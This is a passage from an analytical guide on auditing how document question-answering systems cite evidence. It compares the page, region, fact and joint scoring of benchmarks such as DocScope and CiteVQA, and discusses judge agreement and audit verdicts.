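The judge's kappa is higher than the annotators' alpha, but kappa measures the judge's agreement with the annotators' majority vote, while alpha measures the annotators' agreement with each other. If two of three annotators call a region covered and the third calls it imprecise, two-thirds of the labels match the majority, but only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. Individual annotators matched the majority 89.3% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 did.

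The low alpha still suggests that covered and imprecise are hard to tell apart, so an auditor shouldn't read much into a difference of a point or two in strict F1. The check also can't detect a flaw in the rules, since a person and a model following the same rules will both accept a box around the whole page.

Feng and colleagues also asked whether simple geometry could replace the judge. They calculated IoU, coverage, and the shared area divided by the smaller area for the same regions. They compared these scores with the human labels using Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently a score ranks pairs of regions in the same order as people did. Coverage and the smaller-area measure reached about 0.83 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 did better than all three geometric scores, by 0.047 to 0.075, and Qwen3.6-Plus did slightly better still. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than geometry,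 and GPT-5.4 was worse.

The comparison slightly favours the judges because they use the same three labels as the annotators. A geometric score may rank one covered region above another, which lowers its tau-b if the annotators gave both regions the same label. A fairer test would first sort the geometric scores into three bands.

In a private audit, the auditor can score many regions by geometry alone, because coverage usually gives a clear answer when a system's boxes contain none of a gold region or nearly all of it. She can then send partial overlaps to a model judge, along with list items and charts, where content matters more than area. She should also check for herself any box that covers a large part of the page, since both coverage and DocScope's judge would accept it.

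## Scoring the facts taken from the evidence

Even when a system finds the right row, it can misread a number, take it from the wrong year or drop a qualifier. If the table on page 14 of the running example has columns for this year and last year, the system could give last year's revenue as this year's. If the system leaves out a note under the table that the figures exclude sales to other divisions, a reader who sees only "revenue of 48.0 million euros" may compare it with a competitor's total that includes such sales.

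None of these errors lowers the page score or the region score, and CiteVQA has no separate check for them. Ma and colleagues define supplementary precision, recall and F1, but these all describe boxes, so a misreading usually shows up only if it makes the answer wrong. DocScope checks the facts themselves with a measure called fact consistency, which assesses whether the facts a system states from a page match the gold facts for that page.

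### How DocScope judges a fact

Feng and colleagues use Qwen3.6-Plus as the judge. It works from text alone and sees neither the page nor the boxes. For each gold page, it receives the question, the system's response and the gold facts from that page. It then labels every gold fact in three steps:

1. Find the citations to the gold page. A citation counts only if it has the required format and the right file page number, so "on page 14" in ordinary prose doesn't count. If there are no valid citations, every gold fact on the page fails.
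2. Take the unit of text just before each citation. This is usually one sentence, but it can be a list item or a table row. The judge ignores everything else, including the final answer.
3. Decide whether that text supports the gold fact. It must describe the same object and give the same value, count or relation. A clear paraphrase is enough, but an ambiguous statement fails.

Ignoring the final answer prevents a system from getting credit for a fact it never cited. This could otherwise happen in a simple lookup, where the answer is itself the gold fact.

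The judge also requires the system's sentence to support any qualifier in the gold fact, such as a year, unit or category. For example, "The northern division's revenue was 48.0 million euros" could fail if the gold fact includes the year.

In the running example, the revenue sentence cites page 14 and has the right division and value, so it supports the gold fact. The misplaced box doesn't affect this result, because the judge isn't given it. The headcount sentence cites page 6, so it can't support the gold fact from page 41. Like the region score, fact consistency covers only correctly found pages. Page 14 is the only such page, and the system's evidence supports that page's one gold fact, so the score is 100%. If the score covered both gold facts, it would be 50%. An auditor who reports the 100% should put the page recall next to it.

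### Which facts go in the denominator

Feng and colleagues' formula and their instructions to the judge describe different scores. Let F be the facts the system extracted and F\* the gold facts. The formula is

fact consistency = consistent facts in F ÷ |F|

This is a form of precision, and every invented fact lowers it. But the judge labels gold facts, which leads to a form of recall:

fact recall = supported facts in F\* ÷ |F\*|

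Invented facts don't lower this score, while omitted facts do. The difference can be large. Suppose a page has four gold facts:

| System's response | Consistent ÷ extracted | Supported ÷ gold |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts, plus four invented ones | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% | 4 ÷ 4 = 100% |
| One of the four facts and nothing else | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |

Feng and colleagues write that the label "not consistent" covers both facts the model invents and relevant facts it omits. But an omitted fact can't be among those the model extracted, and the judge's instructions include no step for labelling an invented one. Some of the rules even allow additions, so if a report has 18 charts and a system lists 20, the judge can still accept all 18 gold facts.

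In the published results, Intern-S1-Pro found only about 9% of the gold pages, yet its fact consistency was 38.8%. That is far too high for a share of all gold facts. It would also be surprising as a share of all extracted facts, because three-quarters of the pages the model cited held no gold facts to match. The score therefore probably covers only correctly found pages, as Feng and colleagues intended. It could still be a share of either the gold facts on those pages or the facts the model extracted from them.

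The scoring code that Feng and colleagues promised to release should show which list of facts they counted. Anyone comparing their system with the published scores should check this.

In a private audit, it is better to calculate both recall and precision. The auditor can use DocScope's procedure for recall, but for precision she should compare each extracted fact with the cited page, not with the gold facts. The annotators recorded only what the question needed, so a true statement about the southern division would match no gold fact even though the system didn't invent it.

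### The facts that models report

The table gives DocScope's scores from May 2026 for the six proprietary models and the open model with the highest fact consistency.

| Model | Fact consistency (%) | Strict region F1 (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.4 | 42.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 27.3 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 44.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70.7 | 36.2 | 68.1 |
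| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 39.7 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.4 | 29.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.4 leads by a wide margin on regions but comes last on facts. Feng and colleagues suggest that it can locate evidence but struggles to extract it faithfully. That may be right, and their manual error analysis attributes most fact-stage failures to misread tables, charts and text. But if the score measures recall, GPT-5.4 could also lose points by leaving facts out. For example, a model that reads three figures correctly but includes only two of them in cited sentences would lose a third of its credit.

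DocScope's breakdown of correct answers gives some reason to doubt that GPT-5.4 is generally worse at reading than Claude Opus 4.7. Of the correct answers that cited every gold page, 71.0% of GPT-5.4's and 71.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's had complete facts. The 18-point gap in fact consistency must come from other responses, such as wrong answers, or from GPT-5.4 missing more facts when it misses any.

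Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer accuracy is 11 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, but its fact score is two points lower, so the fact score may partly reflect how much a model writes down. An auditor can check this by reading about 50 failed gold facts and separating those the system contradicted, which are the only ones that are evidence of misreading, from those it never mentioned.

### Agreement between the fact judge and people

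Feng and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority label of human annotators. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.880 when it judged facts one at a time. For the published results they used a cheaper version that judges all the gold facts from a page in one call, and its kappa was 0.827. They suspect that facts in the same batch influence one another, although they had instructed the judge to treat each one independently. The next-best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.791.

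Batching saved about 0.06 cents per question, or roughly 60 cents for one system on all of DocScope's answerable questions. An auditor with a few hundred questions has little reason to accept the lower agreement that comes with batching.

Annotators agreed somewhat more on whether a sentence supports a fact (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) than on whether a box covers a region (0.53). Individual annotators matched the majority 91.8% of the time and the batched judge matched it 93.1% of the time, so a gap of one or two points between systems means little here too.

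Qwen3.6-Plus graded its own responses too. It came second to last in the table above, so any favouritism can't have been strong.

### Checking claims against their own citations

An evaluator can also score facts without any gold evidence, by asking whether each cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced an automatic version of this test for text passages. Their benchmark, ALCE, uses an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another, to calculate two scores:

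- Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation scores 0.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to a fully supported sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the remaining passages support it without that one.

Citation recall is the share of a system's own sentences that their citations support, so despite its name it resembles the precision of the extracted facts. A system that states one well-supported fact and leaves out three others scores 100%.

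In the running example, the system writes three sentences before its final answer. Page 14 supports the revenue sentence that cites it, page 6 doesn't support the headcount sentence that cites it, and the division sentence has no citation. Citation recall is one in three, and citation precision is one in two. If the auditor gives the entailment model only the boxed regions, the revenue sentence fails too, because the box contains the southern division's figure, and both scores drop to 0. This stricter version catches an error that DocScope's fact judge can't detect.

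Gao and colleagues' results are now dated, but one of their experiments still shows how good answers can come with bad citations. They had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, nearly as many as the 40.4% when ChatGPT read five passages first. But citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when it read the passages. On questions that call for longer explanations, citation recall was only 51.1% even when ChatGPT read the passages first.

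Human and automatic judgments agreed fairly well on citation recall (a kappa of 0.698) and less well on citation precision (0.525). Gao and colleagues point out that the precision score handles partial support poorly. For example, a system might state the revenue and headcount in one sentence and cite pages 3, 14 and 41, where pages 3 and 14 both give the revenue and page 41 gives the headcount. Pages 3 and 14 each count as irrelevant, because neither supports the whole sentence alone and the sentence is still supported if either one is removed. Precision is therefore one in three, although every cited page supports part of the sentence. DocScope prevents this by allowing only one fact and one citation per sentence.

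Penalising the division sentence is also unreasonable, since no page contains the result. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, which tests answers about video and audio. They discard sentences of pure reasoning, split the others into single facts, and calculate precision and recall over those facts. They then multiply the F1 by coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have a citation, so that a model can't score well by citing only its safest claims. The running example has full coverage and an F1 of 0.5, so it scores 0.5.

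Their small human evaluation covered ten responses per model from each of two datasets. On lecture-style videos, Gemini 3 Pro had an answer accuracy of 86.0% but a combined score of 16.3. It left about 40% of its checkable sentences uncited, and most of the citations it gave were poor.

### Evidence chains in scientific papers

Two benchmarks from early 2026 score the facts as part of a longer chain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIN-Bench*, ask models to support answers about scientific papers with an ordered list of figures, each paired with a text explaining what it contributes. They score the list in three ways:

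- Matching: when the model cites a gold figure, a judge compares the model's text with the reference text and gives 0 to 3 points, which the software rescales to run from 0 to 1.
- Relevance: this is an F1 over the pairs, where a pair counts only if the figure is right and its text earns at least 2 points.
- Logic: this measures whether the matched figures appear in the reference order, from 0 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order.

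The overall score is the plain average of these three and the answer score. On the 158 question-answering samples, GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on answers (0.767 against 0.726) but lower on relevance (0.336 against 0.454). Gemini 3 Pro therefore led overall, 0.567 to 0.522.

Ren and colleagues call their principle "No Evidence, No Score", but their scoring still gives a quarter of the marks to a model that answers perfectly and cites no correct figure. Qwen3-VL-2B, the weakest model they tested, scored about the same for its answers and evidence together. The logic score is hard to interpret because a random order averages 0.5, while a response with fewer than two matched figures gets 0. GPT-5 scored 0.578, which could mean that it orders figures little better than chance, or that it orders them well but often finds too few to compare.

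Their judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, has a reference text to compare against, and its scores correlate reasonably well with human ratings, at 0.81 for matching and 0.90 for answers on these questions. Another of their tests suggests that models do much worse when they have to decide without a reference whether evidence is sufficient. Ren and colleagues gave models correct answers with evidence that nearly, but not quite, supported them. GPT-5 rejected the evidence in only 5 of 24 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 6, although both rejected all the plainly irrelevant evidence. Other models had disagreed about the near misses, so some of the labels may be debatable. The result is still a reason to test any judge on near misses, such as the southern division's row, before using it to score citations without gold facts.

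*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) uses broader ratings. Its benchmark has 11,857 model-written questions about 262 computer science papers, each with an annotated chain of evidence. Qwen-Plus rates every response from 0 to 5 for answer accuracy, for fidelity to the evidence, and for an overall "audit" score. ChatGPT-5 received 4.53 for accuracy and 4.57 for fidelity, and Gemini 3 received 4.15 and 4.28. The evidence scored no worse than the answers, unlike in DocScope and SIN-Bench. This may be because the papers are easier to work with than long reports, or because a single rating is too lenient to reflect one missing fact.

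A retrieval experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. When Gemini 3 received only the three pages that a search tool ranked most relevant, its accuracy rating fell by 1.78 points and its fidelity rating by only 0.74. Its responses may have been consistent with the retrieved pages but missed facts from the rest of the paper. Separate counts of unsupported and missing facts, which a fidelity rating combines, would show whether this happened.

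Xiang, Han and Ding also found that tables were the hardest type of evidence. Gemini 3's fidelity averaged 4.56 when the main evidence was text and 3.79 when it was a table. Comparisons within one model are safer than comparisons between models, because the number of rated responses varied greatly from model to model. For example, on questions that compare several items, the best results cover 1,908 responses for ChatGPT-5 but only 102 for Qwen3.

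### When a fact has several sources

Scores based on gold evidence can penalise a correct fact cited from an unlisted page, as the duplicates in DocScope showed. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could happen. They broke questions from MMLongBench-Doc into "fact units", the separate facts an answer needs, and searched each document for other places where those facts appear. The running example has two units, the revenue and the headcount.

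A passage counts as a strict copy only if it gives the same value for the same thing. "Nearly 50 million euros" would be a loose copy of the revenue, and a reader couldn't use it to confirm a figure of 150,000 euros per employee. In 19.5% of the test questions, at least one required fact had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. About half of these questions had a copy in a different form, typically a sentence repeating a value from a chart.

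A language model did the annotation, but two people independently reviewed 60 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and another benchmark, MMDocRAG. They confirmed all the copies they checked in MMLongBench-Doc and found some the model had missed. Correcting for the missed copies raises the estimate to 30–33%, though the correction is based on only 15 questions.

Copies also affect rankings. In MMDocRAG, models choose supporting quotations from a list of candidates. In nearly half the questions, some gold quotations repeated each other, and the original score rewarded systems for citing all of them. When Yuan and colleagues rescored published outputs to give credit for strict copies, 11% of the pairwise orderings among 65 competitive systems reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, while a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. These models are old, but repeated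 gold quotations probably still affect rankings.

An auditor can allow for copies by listing the acceptable pages for each fact: 3 or 14 for the revenue, and 41 for the headcount. The fact judge can then accept a citation to any page on the fact's list. With many facts, this is simpler than the alternative evidence sets described earlier, because ten facts with two sources each could require up to 1,024 sets but only ten lists.

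## Combining the stages into one verdict

With the facts scored, the auditor has a result for every stage of the running example. She still has to decide whether the answer as a whole counts as properly supported.

| Stage | DocScope's scoring | Scoring against all the gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1 of 2 gold pages cited | 1 of 2 gold pages cited |
| Regions | 0 of 1 covered | 0 of 2 covered |
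| Facts | 1 of 1 supported | 1 of 2 supported |
| Answer | Correct | Correct |

The columns differ because of stage decoupling. Feng and colleagues leave page 41, which the system missed, out of the region and fact scores.

### What decoupling reveals and hides

Decoupling makes it easier to locate a fault. The system supported the only gold fact on the page it found, so its problem is with citing the right pages. Without decoupling, one wrong page would count three times, as a missing page, a missing region and a missing fact. The auditor might then have seen a fact score of 50% and looked for misread numbers.

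The drawback is that the later scores don't count what the system missed. A system that found only the easiest page in each document could get excellent region and fact scores. Multiplying by page recall, as with the region scores, roughly corrects for this. If DocScope's fact consistency is a share of gold facts, Claude Opus 4.7 supported about 68% of all gold facts (0.88 × 77.4) and GPT-5.4 about 43% (0.724 × 59.4). The gap between them grows from 18 points to 25, so decoupling favoured GPT-5.4 on facts as well as regions.

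### Why the averages don't give a verdict

Suppose a system gives 100 correct answers, of which 80 have complete pages, 80 have complete regions and 80 have complete facts. If the same 20 answers fail at every stage, the other 80 have a complete chain. If the failures all fall on different answers, only 40 do. The stage averages are the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to judge each answer separately and then count the ones that pass every stage.

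Two text-only datasets from 2018 already scored answers and evidence together. In FEVER, a system labels a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. For a supported or refuted claim, the system earns credit only if its label is right and the sentences it cites include at least one complete set of evidence. FEVER allows several alternative sets per claim, like those recommended earlier for repeated figures.

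HotpotQA's joint score gives partial credit. It multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into an F1. For the pages in the running example, joint precision and joint recall are both 1 × 0.5, so the joint F1 is 0.5. FEVER's rule would give the same output no credit because the headcount evidence is missing.

Partial credit helps a developer see small improvements. For an audit, FEVER's approach seems better, because a reader who can confirm the revenue but not the headcount still can't confirm the revenue per employee.

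### Complete chains among DocScope's correct answers

Feng and colleagues sort correct answers on DocScope into three groups. An answer has a complete evidence chain if its citations cover all the gold pages, regions and facts. It is "completely unreliable" if coverage of all three is incomplete, and partially reliable otherwise. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of complete chains, with 29.06% of its correct answers complete, 51.92% partially reliable and 19.02% completely unreliable.

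The table gives the breakdown for the six proprietary models, as percentages of each model's correct answers.

| Model | All complete | Only regions incomplete | Only facts incomplete | Regions and facts incomplete | Pages incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.2 | 40.0 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 19.2 |
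| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 19.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 44.0 | 3.4 | 23.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 9.0 | 41.3 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 22.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest answer accuracy and the second-lowest share of complete chains.

The rule is harder to satisfy when a question needs more evidence. DocScope's questions have about four gold regions on average. If a system covered each region 80% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would cover all four regions for only 41% of four-region questions (0.8⁴). Sourati and colleagues report that only 18.92% of VELD-QA questions draw on more than one element. The rule would be much easier to satisfy there, so a completeness rate is hard to interpret without the amount of evidence per question.

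### One missed page puts an answer in the worst class

"Completely unreliable" suggests that nothing in the chain is usable. The published counts point to a much lower bar.

The completeness check must be counting the regions and facts on a missed gold page as missing too, which makes all three parts incomplete at once. If the check used decoupling, an answer that cites one of two gold pages and gets everything right on that page would be incomplete only in its pages, and would count as partially reliable. Such answers can't be that rare, yet the partially reliable class has at most two answers for any of the 18 models in the breakdown.

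Missing a single page thus seems enough to put an answer in the worst class. An answer that perfectly cites four of its five gold pages would be in the same class as an answer with no citations. The running example also belongs there, although its revenue citation leads to the right table.

The worst class also seems to include correct refusals to answer DocScope's unanswerable questions, which have no gold page to cite. The totals in the breakdown are too large to cover only answerable questions, so they must include these refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly refused 36 questions, and none of its other classes holds more than 26 answers, so if all the refusals went into one class, it was the worst one.

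Refusals would account for 22 of GPT-5.4's 89 "completely unreliable" answers and 37 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 75. Without them, the share of completely unreliable answers falls from 19% to about 15% for GPT-5.4 and from nearly 15% to about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shares of complete chains rise by only a percentage point or two, so the main finding still holds.

The counts also differ slightly. DocScope's test split has 730 questions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 78.9% corresponds to 576 correct answers, but the breakdown lists 591. Dividing each model's total correct answers in the breakdown by its accuracy gives about 750 questions. The surplus of correct answers is larger for the stronger models, as it would be if the breakdown covered about 20 extra questions.

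One possible explanation is that Feng and colleagues calculated the breakdown before they finished removing questions. Their screen for personal data came after annotation and removed 41 questions from the whole dataset, about 27 of which would have been in the test split. This is a guess, but 15 extra answers out of 591 couldn't change the percentages much.

### Leaving the boxes out

For many readers, the right page and a correctly stated fact are enough. They can find a table on the page themselves. If the verdict ignores the boxes, an answer passes when its pages and facts are both complete:

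| Model | Pages, regions and facts complete (%) | Pages and facts complete (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.4 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 9.0 | 50.3 |

GPT-5.4 falls from first place to fifth. The top five are within six points, and each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so their order is uncertain. But it seems clear that GPT-5.4's lead in complete chains comes from its boxes, which DocScope's judge accepts however large they are.

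For most of these models, around 40% of correct answers still fail this looser verdict. Poor boxes therefore explain much of DocScope's headline result, but far from all of it.

A misplaced box is also only a weak sign of a misread fact. Among GPT-5.4's correct answers that cited every gold page, 75% of those with complete regions also had complete facts, compared with 67% of those with incomplete regions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 81% and 65%. Even these modest differences may arise because questions with many regions also have many facts, which makes both harder to complete. An auditor who discards every answer with a misplaced box will therefore discard many whose facts were read correctly.

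### How Strict Attributed Accuracy works

For CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues use a different all-or-nothing verdict, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA). An answer earns credit if

answer grade ≥ 4, and either relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6

Otherwise it gets nothing. A model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, grades the answer and the relevance of the citations from 0 to 5. Recall is the region recall described earlier, written here as a fraction from 0 to 1.

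The recall threshold has an odd effect, because a system can only match whole elements:

| Crucial elements | Matches needed | Recall with one match fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.40 |

To pass by recall, a system must match every crucial element when a question has one or two, but it can miss one when there are three. Most CiteVQA questions have only one or two. Every question has at least one and the average is about 1.57, so no more than 28% of questions can have three or more.

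The relevance grade gives systems another way to pass. The judge sees the cited regions as images placed in the model's answer and grades how well they support it. Ma and colleagues describe this as a safety net for good citations that fall outside the crucial evidence. In one of their examples, the question is how much the electronic energy gap of niobium dioxide widens between two states. Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 and correctly answered 0.26 electronvolts, but its boxes matched only half the crucial evidence. The judge gave its citations a 4, so the answer earned credit.

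In another example, much like the running one, the question asks for the hourly rates of two roles in each optional extension year of a contract. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but cited the wrong pricing table, which lists $145 where the right one lists $170. It got 5 for the answer, 1 for relevance and 0 for recall, so it earned no credit. The system in the running example would fail in the same way, because its boxes match neither gold element and don't show the northern division's revenue or headcount.

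The relevance grade strongly affects the results. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31.0%. Every answer that passes by recall has a recall of at least 0.6, so at most 52% of its answers could have passed that way (31.0 ÷ 0.6). Since 59.0% earned credit, at least 7% passed on relevance alone, and the real share is probably much higher because most questions require full recall.

Under the judge's instructions, most good answers should score 3 or 4 for relevance, and the judge should choose the lower grade when in doubt. A citation that covers most of the evidence but is slightly misaligned gets a 3, and one that contains the core evidence with minor flaws gets a 4. The pass mark lies between these two grades, so a slightly more lenient judge could raise SAA considerably.

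Ma and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 200 samples. For GPT-5.4's citations, the average relevance grade was 3.08 from the judge and 2.92 from the experts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's citations, the averages were 4.12 from the judge and 4.03 from the experts. They found no statistically significant difference between the judge's grades and the experts' grades.

That is reassuring about the averages, but SAA depends on individual grades. If the judge gave one answer a 3 and another a 5 while an expert gave both a 4, the averages would match, but the judge and the expert would disagree about which answers pass. A better check would measure how often the judge and the experts agree on whether an answer passes, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa.

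The recall condition also puts no limit on extra citations. CiteVQA's cap on response length makes it impractical to box everything in a long document, but an auditor who adopts SAA should still report how many boxes the system cites per answer.

### What the gap between answers and SAA measures

The table compares answer scores and SAA for six of the models.

| Model | Answer score | SAA |
|---|---|---|
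| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

SAA is a share of answers, while the answer score is an average grade multiplied by 20 to fit a 100-point scale. The 28.1-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores is therefore not the percentage of its answers that were right but badly cited.

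Subtracting SAA from the answer score doesn't reliably give the percentage of answers that were right but badly cited. Suppose two systems both have an answer score of 80 and an SAA of 60, a difference of 20. The first gets a 4 out of 5 for every answer, so all its answers pass the answer condition and 40% were right but badly cited. The second gets a 5 for 80% of its answers and a 0 for the rest, so only 20% were right but badly cited.

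If the judge gives whole-number grades, the published averages limit the share of answers that could have been good but had a failed citation. GPT-5.4's average grade was 4.355 out of 5. At least 68% of its answers must have passed the answer condition, which is the share if every passing answer got a 5 and every failing one a 3. At most, all of them passed. Subtracting the 59.0% that earned credit leaves 9% to 41% of its answers that could have been good but had a failed citation. The range is 0% to 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% to 82.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

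CiteVQA's breakdown of failures can narrow these ranges if it covers the same models. Between 36% and 57% of each model's failures had a good answer. Those failures would make up 9% to 14% of all Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 15% to 23% of GPT-5.4's. For Qwen3.6-Plus they would make up 30% to 47%, which barely reaches the bottom of the range calculated from its grades, so the breakdown may not include that model.

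Even with these wide ranges, Qwen3.6-Plus has a severe problem, because about half or more of its answers are good but not supported by its citations. The published scores don't rule out a small problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ma and colleagues call this failure, a correct answer attached to the wrong evidence, "attribution hallucination". The term fits GPT-5.4's citation of the wrong pricing table, but it fits less well if the model read the right table and only got the page number or coordinates wrong.

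### Why the benchmarks rank the models differently

GPT-5.4 has twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of complete chains in DocScope but trails Gemini by 17 points on SAA. These results conflict partly because DocScope's rate is a share of correct answers only, while SAA is a share of all questions. The table puts both on the same basis.

| Measure, as a share of all questions (%) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
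|---|---|---|
| DocScope: pages, regions and facts complete, answer correct | About 18 | About 11 |
| DocScope: pages and facts complete, answer correct | About 36 | About 46 |
| CiteVQA: SAA | 59.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answers more questions correctly than GPT-5.4, which reduces GPT-5.4's lead in DocScope. Gemini leads in DocScope too if the boxes aren't counted. It also finds more of the gold pages in both benchmarks, so the benchmarks' disagreement is about regions.

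Box size, coordinate formats and the form in which each model received the document could all contribute, and the published results can't separate their effects. Neither benchmark is enough to conclude that one of these models is better at pointing to evidence in general, so an auditor should test both with the input and box format she plans to use.

The verdicts also differ in difficulty. A system must cover about four regions and five facts on an average question to get a complete chain in DocScope. For SAA, it usually has to match one or two crucial elements and doesn't have to state facts separately, and the relevance judge can still pass it if it misses those elements. The difference in the size of the gap between answers and evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether one set of documents is harder than the other.

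Results also vary with the kind of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an SAA of 85.0 on academic and technical documents, but no model scored above 63.3 on publishing and media. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the standard layouts of academic papers and the more complex designs of newspapers and magazines. A company that works mainly with illustrated brochures can expect results below the overall score.

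Both sets of scores date from May 2026. Sourati and colleagues reported answer scores for newer models in October, but those scores can't substitute for chain scores.

### Questions the document can't answer

Suppose the annual report in the running example gave the northern division's revenue but never its headcount. The right response would be that the report doesn't contain the answer. No single region on a page could prove this, because showing that the headcount is missing requires the whole document.

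For unanswerable questions, Feng and colleagues score only the answer, so a model that writes "Unanswerable" gets credit whether or not its citations are sensible. CiteVQA has no unanswerable questions because each of its questions must have a crucial element.

DocScope's test split has 49 unanswerable questions, to judge from the reported percentages.

| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly refused (%) | Answerable questions correct (%) |
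|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.7 | 48.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.9 | 64.0 |

A high refusal score isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that refused every question would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Gemma 4 26B may refuse somewhat too often, although its wrong answers could have other causes. GPT-5.4 has a more dangerous problem. It answered 27 of the 49 questions it should have refused, and a user could easily mistake an invented figure for a real one.

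Unanswerable questions are also hard to write. The model that wrote DocScope's unanswerable questions saw only part of each document, so the answers could still appear elsewhere. Annotators then had to search the whole document to rule that out. In a private audit, it is easier to take an answerable question, remove every passage that supports the answer, and use text search to check that no copy remains.

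An auditor can hold refusals to a slightly higher standard than DocScope does. In a useful refusal, the system names the missing fact and cites what it did find, for example, "The report gives the northern division's revenue on page 14 but no divisional headcount." A reader can then confirm the revenue and search for the headcount. The auditor should report results for refusals separately from those for evidence chains, and include how often the system refuses questions it could have answered.

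### How reliable is the combined verdict?

The answer is the easiest part of the chain to grade. Feng and colleagues use Qwen3.6-Plus as the judge and give it the question, the gold answer and the model's answer. It ignores differences in formatting but rejects an answer that omits a required item or adds a false statement to a correct one. On 150 answers, it matched the human majority 97.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.946. Four other judges had kappas of 0.92 to 0.93, a difference of only one or two answers, so any of the five would work.

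They also tried MMLongBench-Doc's older method, which extracts a short answer before grading. Its grades matched human grades on only 80% of the same answers. They suggest that it works poorly on the long explanations and implicit answers that newer models write. Differences between old and new answer scores may therefore partly reflect the change in grading.

The human annotators agreed much more on answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89) than on facts or regions. A verdict that requires all three to be right depends as much on the less reliable fact and region labels as on the answer labels.

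Errors also accumulate across a question's regions. DocScope's region judge matches the human majority on 89.5% of regions. If its errors were independent, it would label all four regions of a typical question correctly only 64% of the time (0.895⁴). Many of these errors wouldn't change the verdict, because the chain is already broken elsewhere, but a single error can make a complete chain look broken. Before an auditor rejects a system for having too few complete chains, she should check the answers that failed because of a single region.

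### Do better citations go with better answers?

The joint score might reflect accuracy as well as verifiability if models that cite well also answer well. Ma and colleagues grouped CiteVQA's answers by evidence quality, measured as the higher of relevance and recall on a 100-point scale. Below about 30 points, they saw no clear relation between evidence quality and answer score, since many answers were good despite bad citations. Above that, the answer score tended to rise with evidence quality, though unevenly.

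They take this as a hint that locating the evidence precisely may help a model answer. That is plausible, but a hard question could just as well lower both scores. The measures also overlap, because the judge sees the reference answer when it grades relevance and checks whether the citations support what the model wrote. A wrong answer may therefore get a lower relevance grade even if the model boxed the right table.

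The relation could still be useful in practice. A poor citation would be a reason to check an answer more carefully, but not to reject it outright, because many correct answers come with poor citations.

### A verdict for a private audit

An auditor doesn't have to copy either benchmark. For most purposes, she could use two pass marks:

- **Checkable by page:** the answer is correct, and the system states every required fact and cites an acceptable page for it.
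- **Checkable by region:** the answer also has boxes that contain the evidence for each fact, and no box covers more of the page than a limit set in advance.

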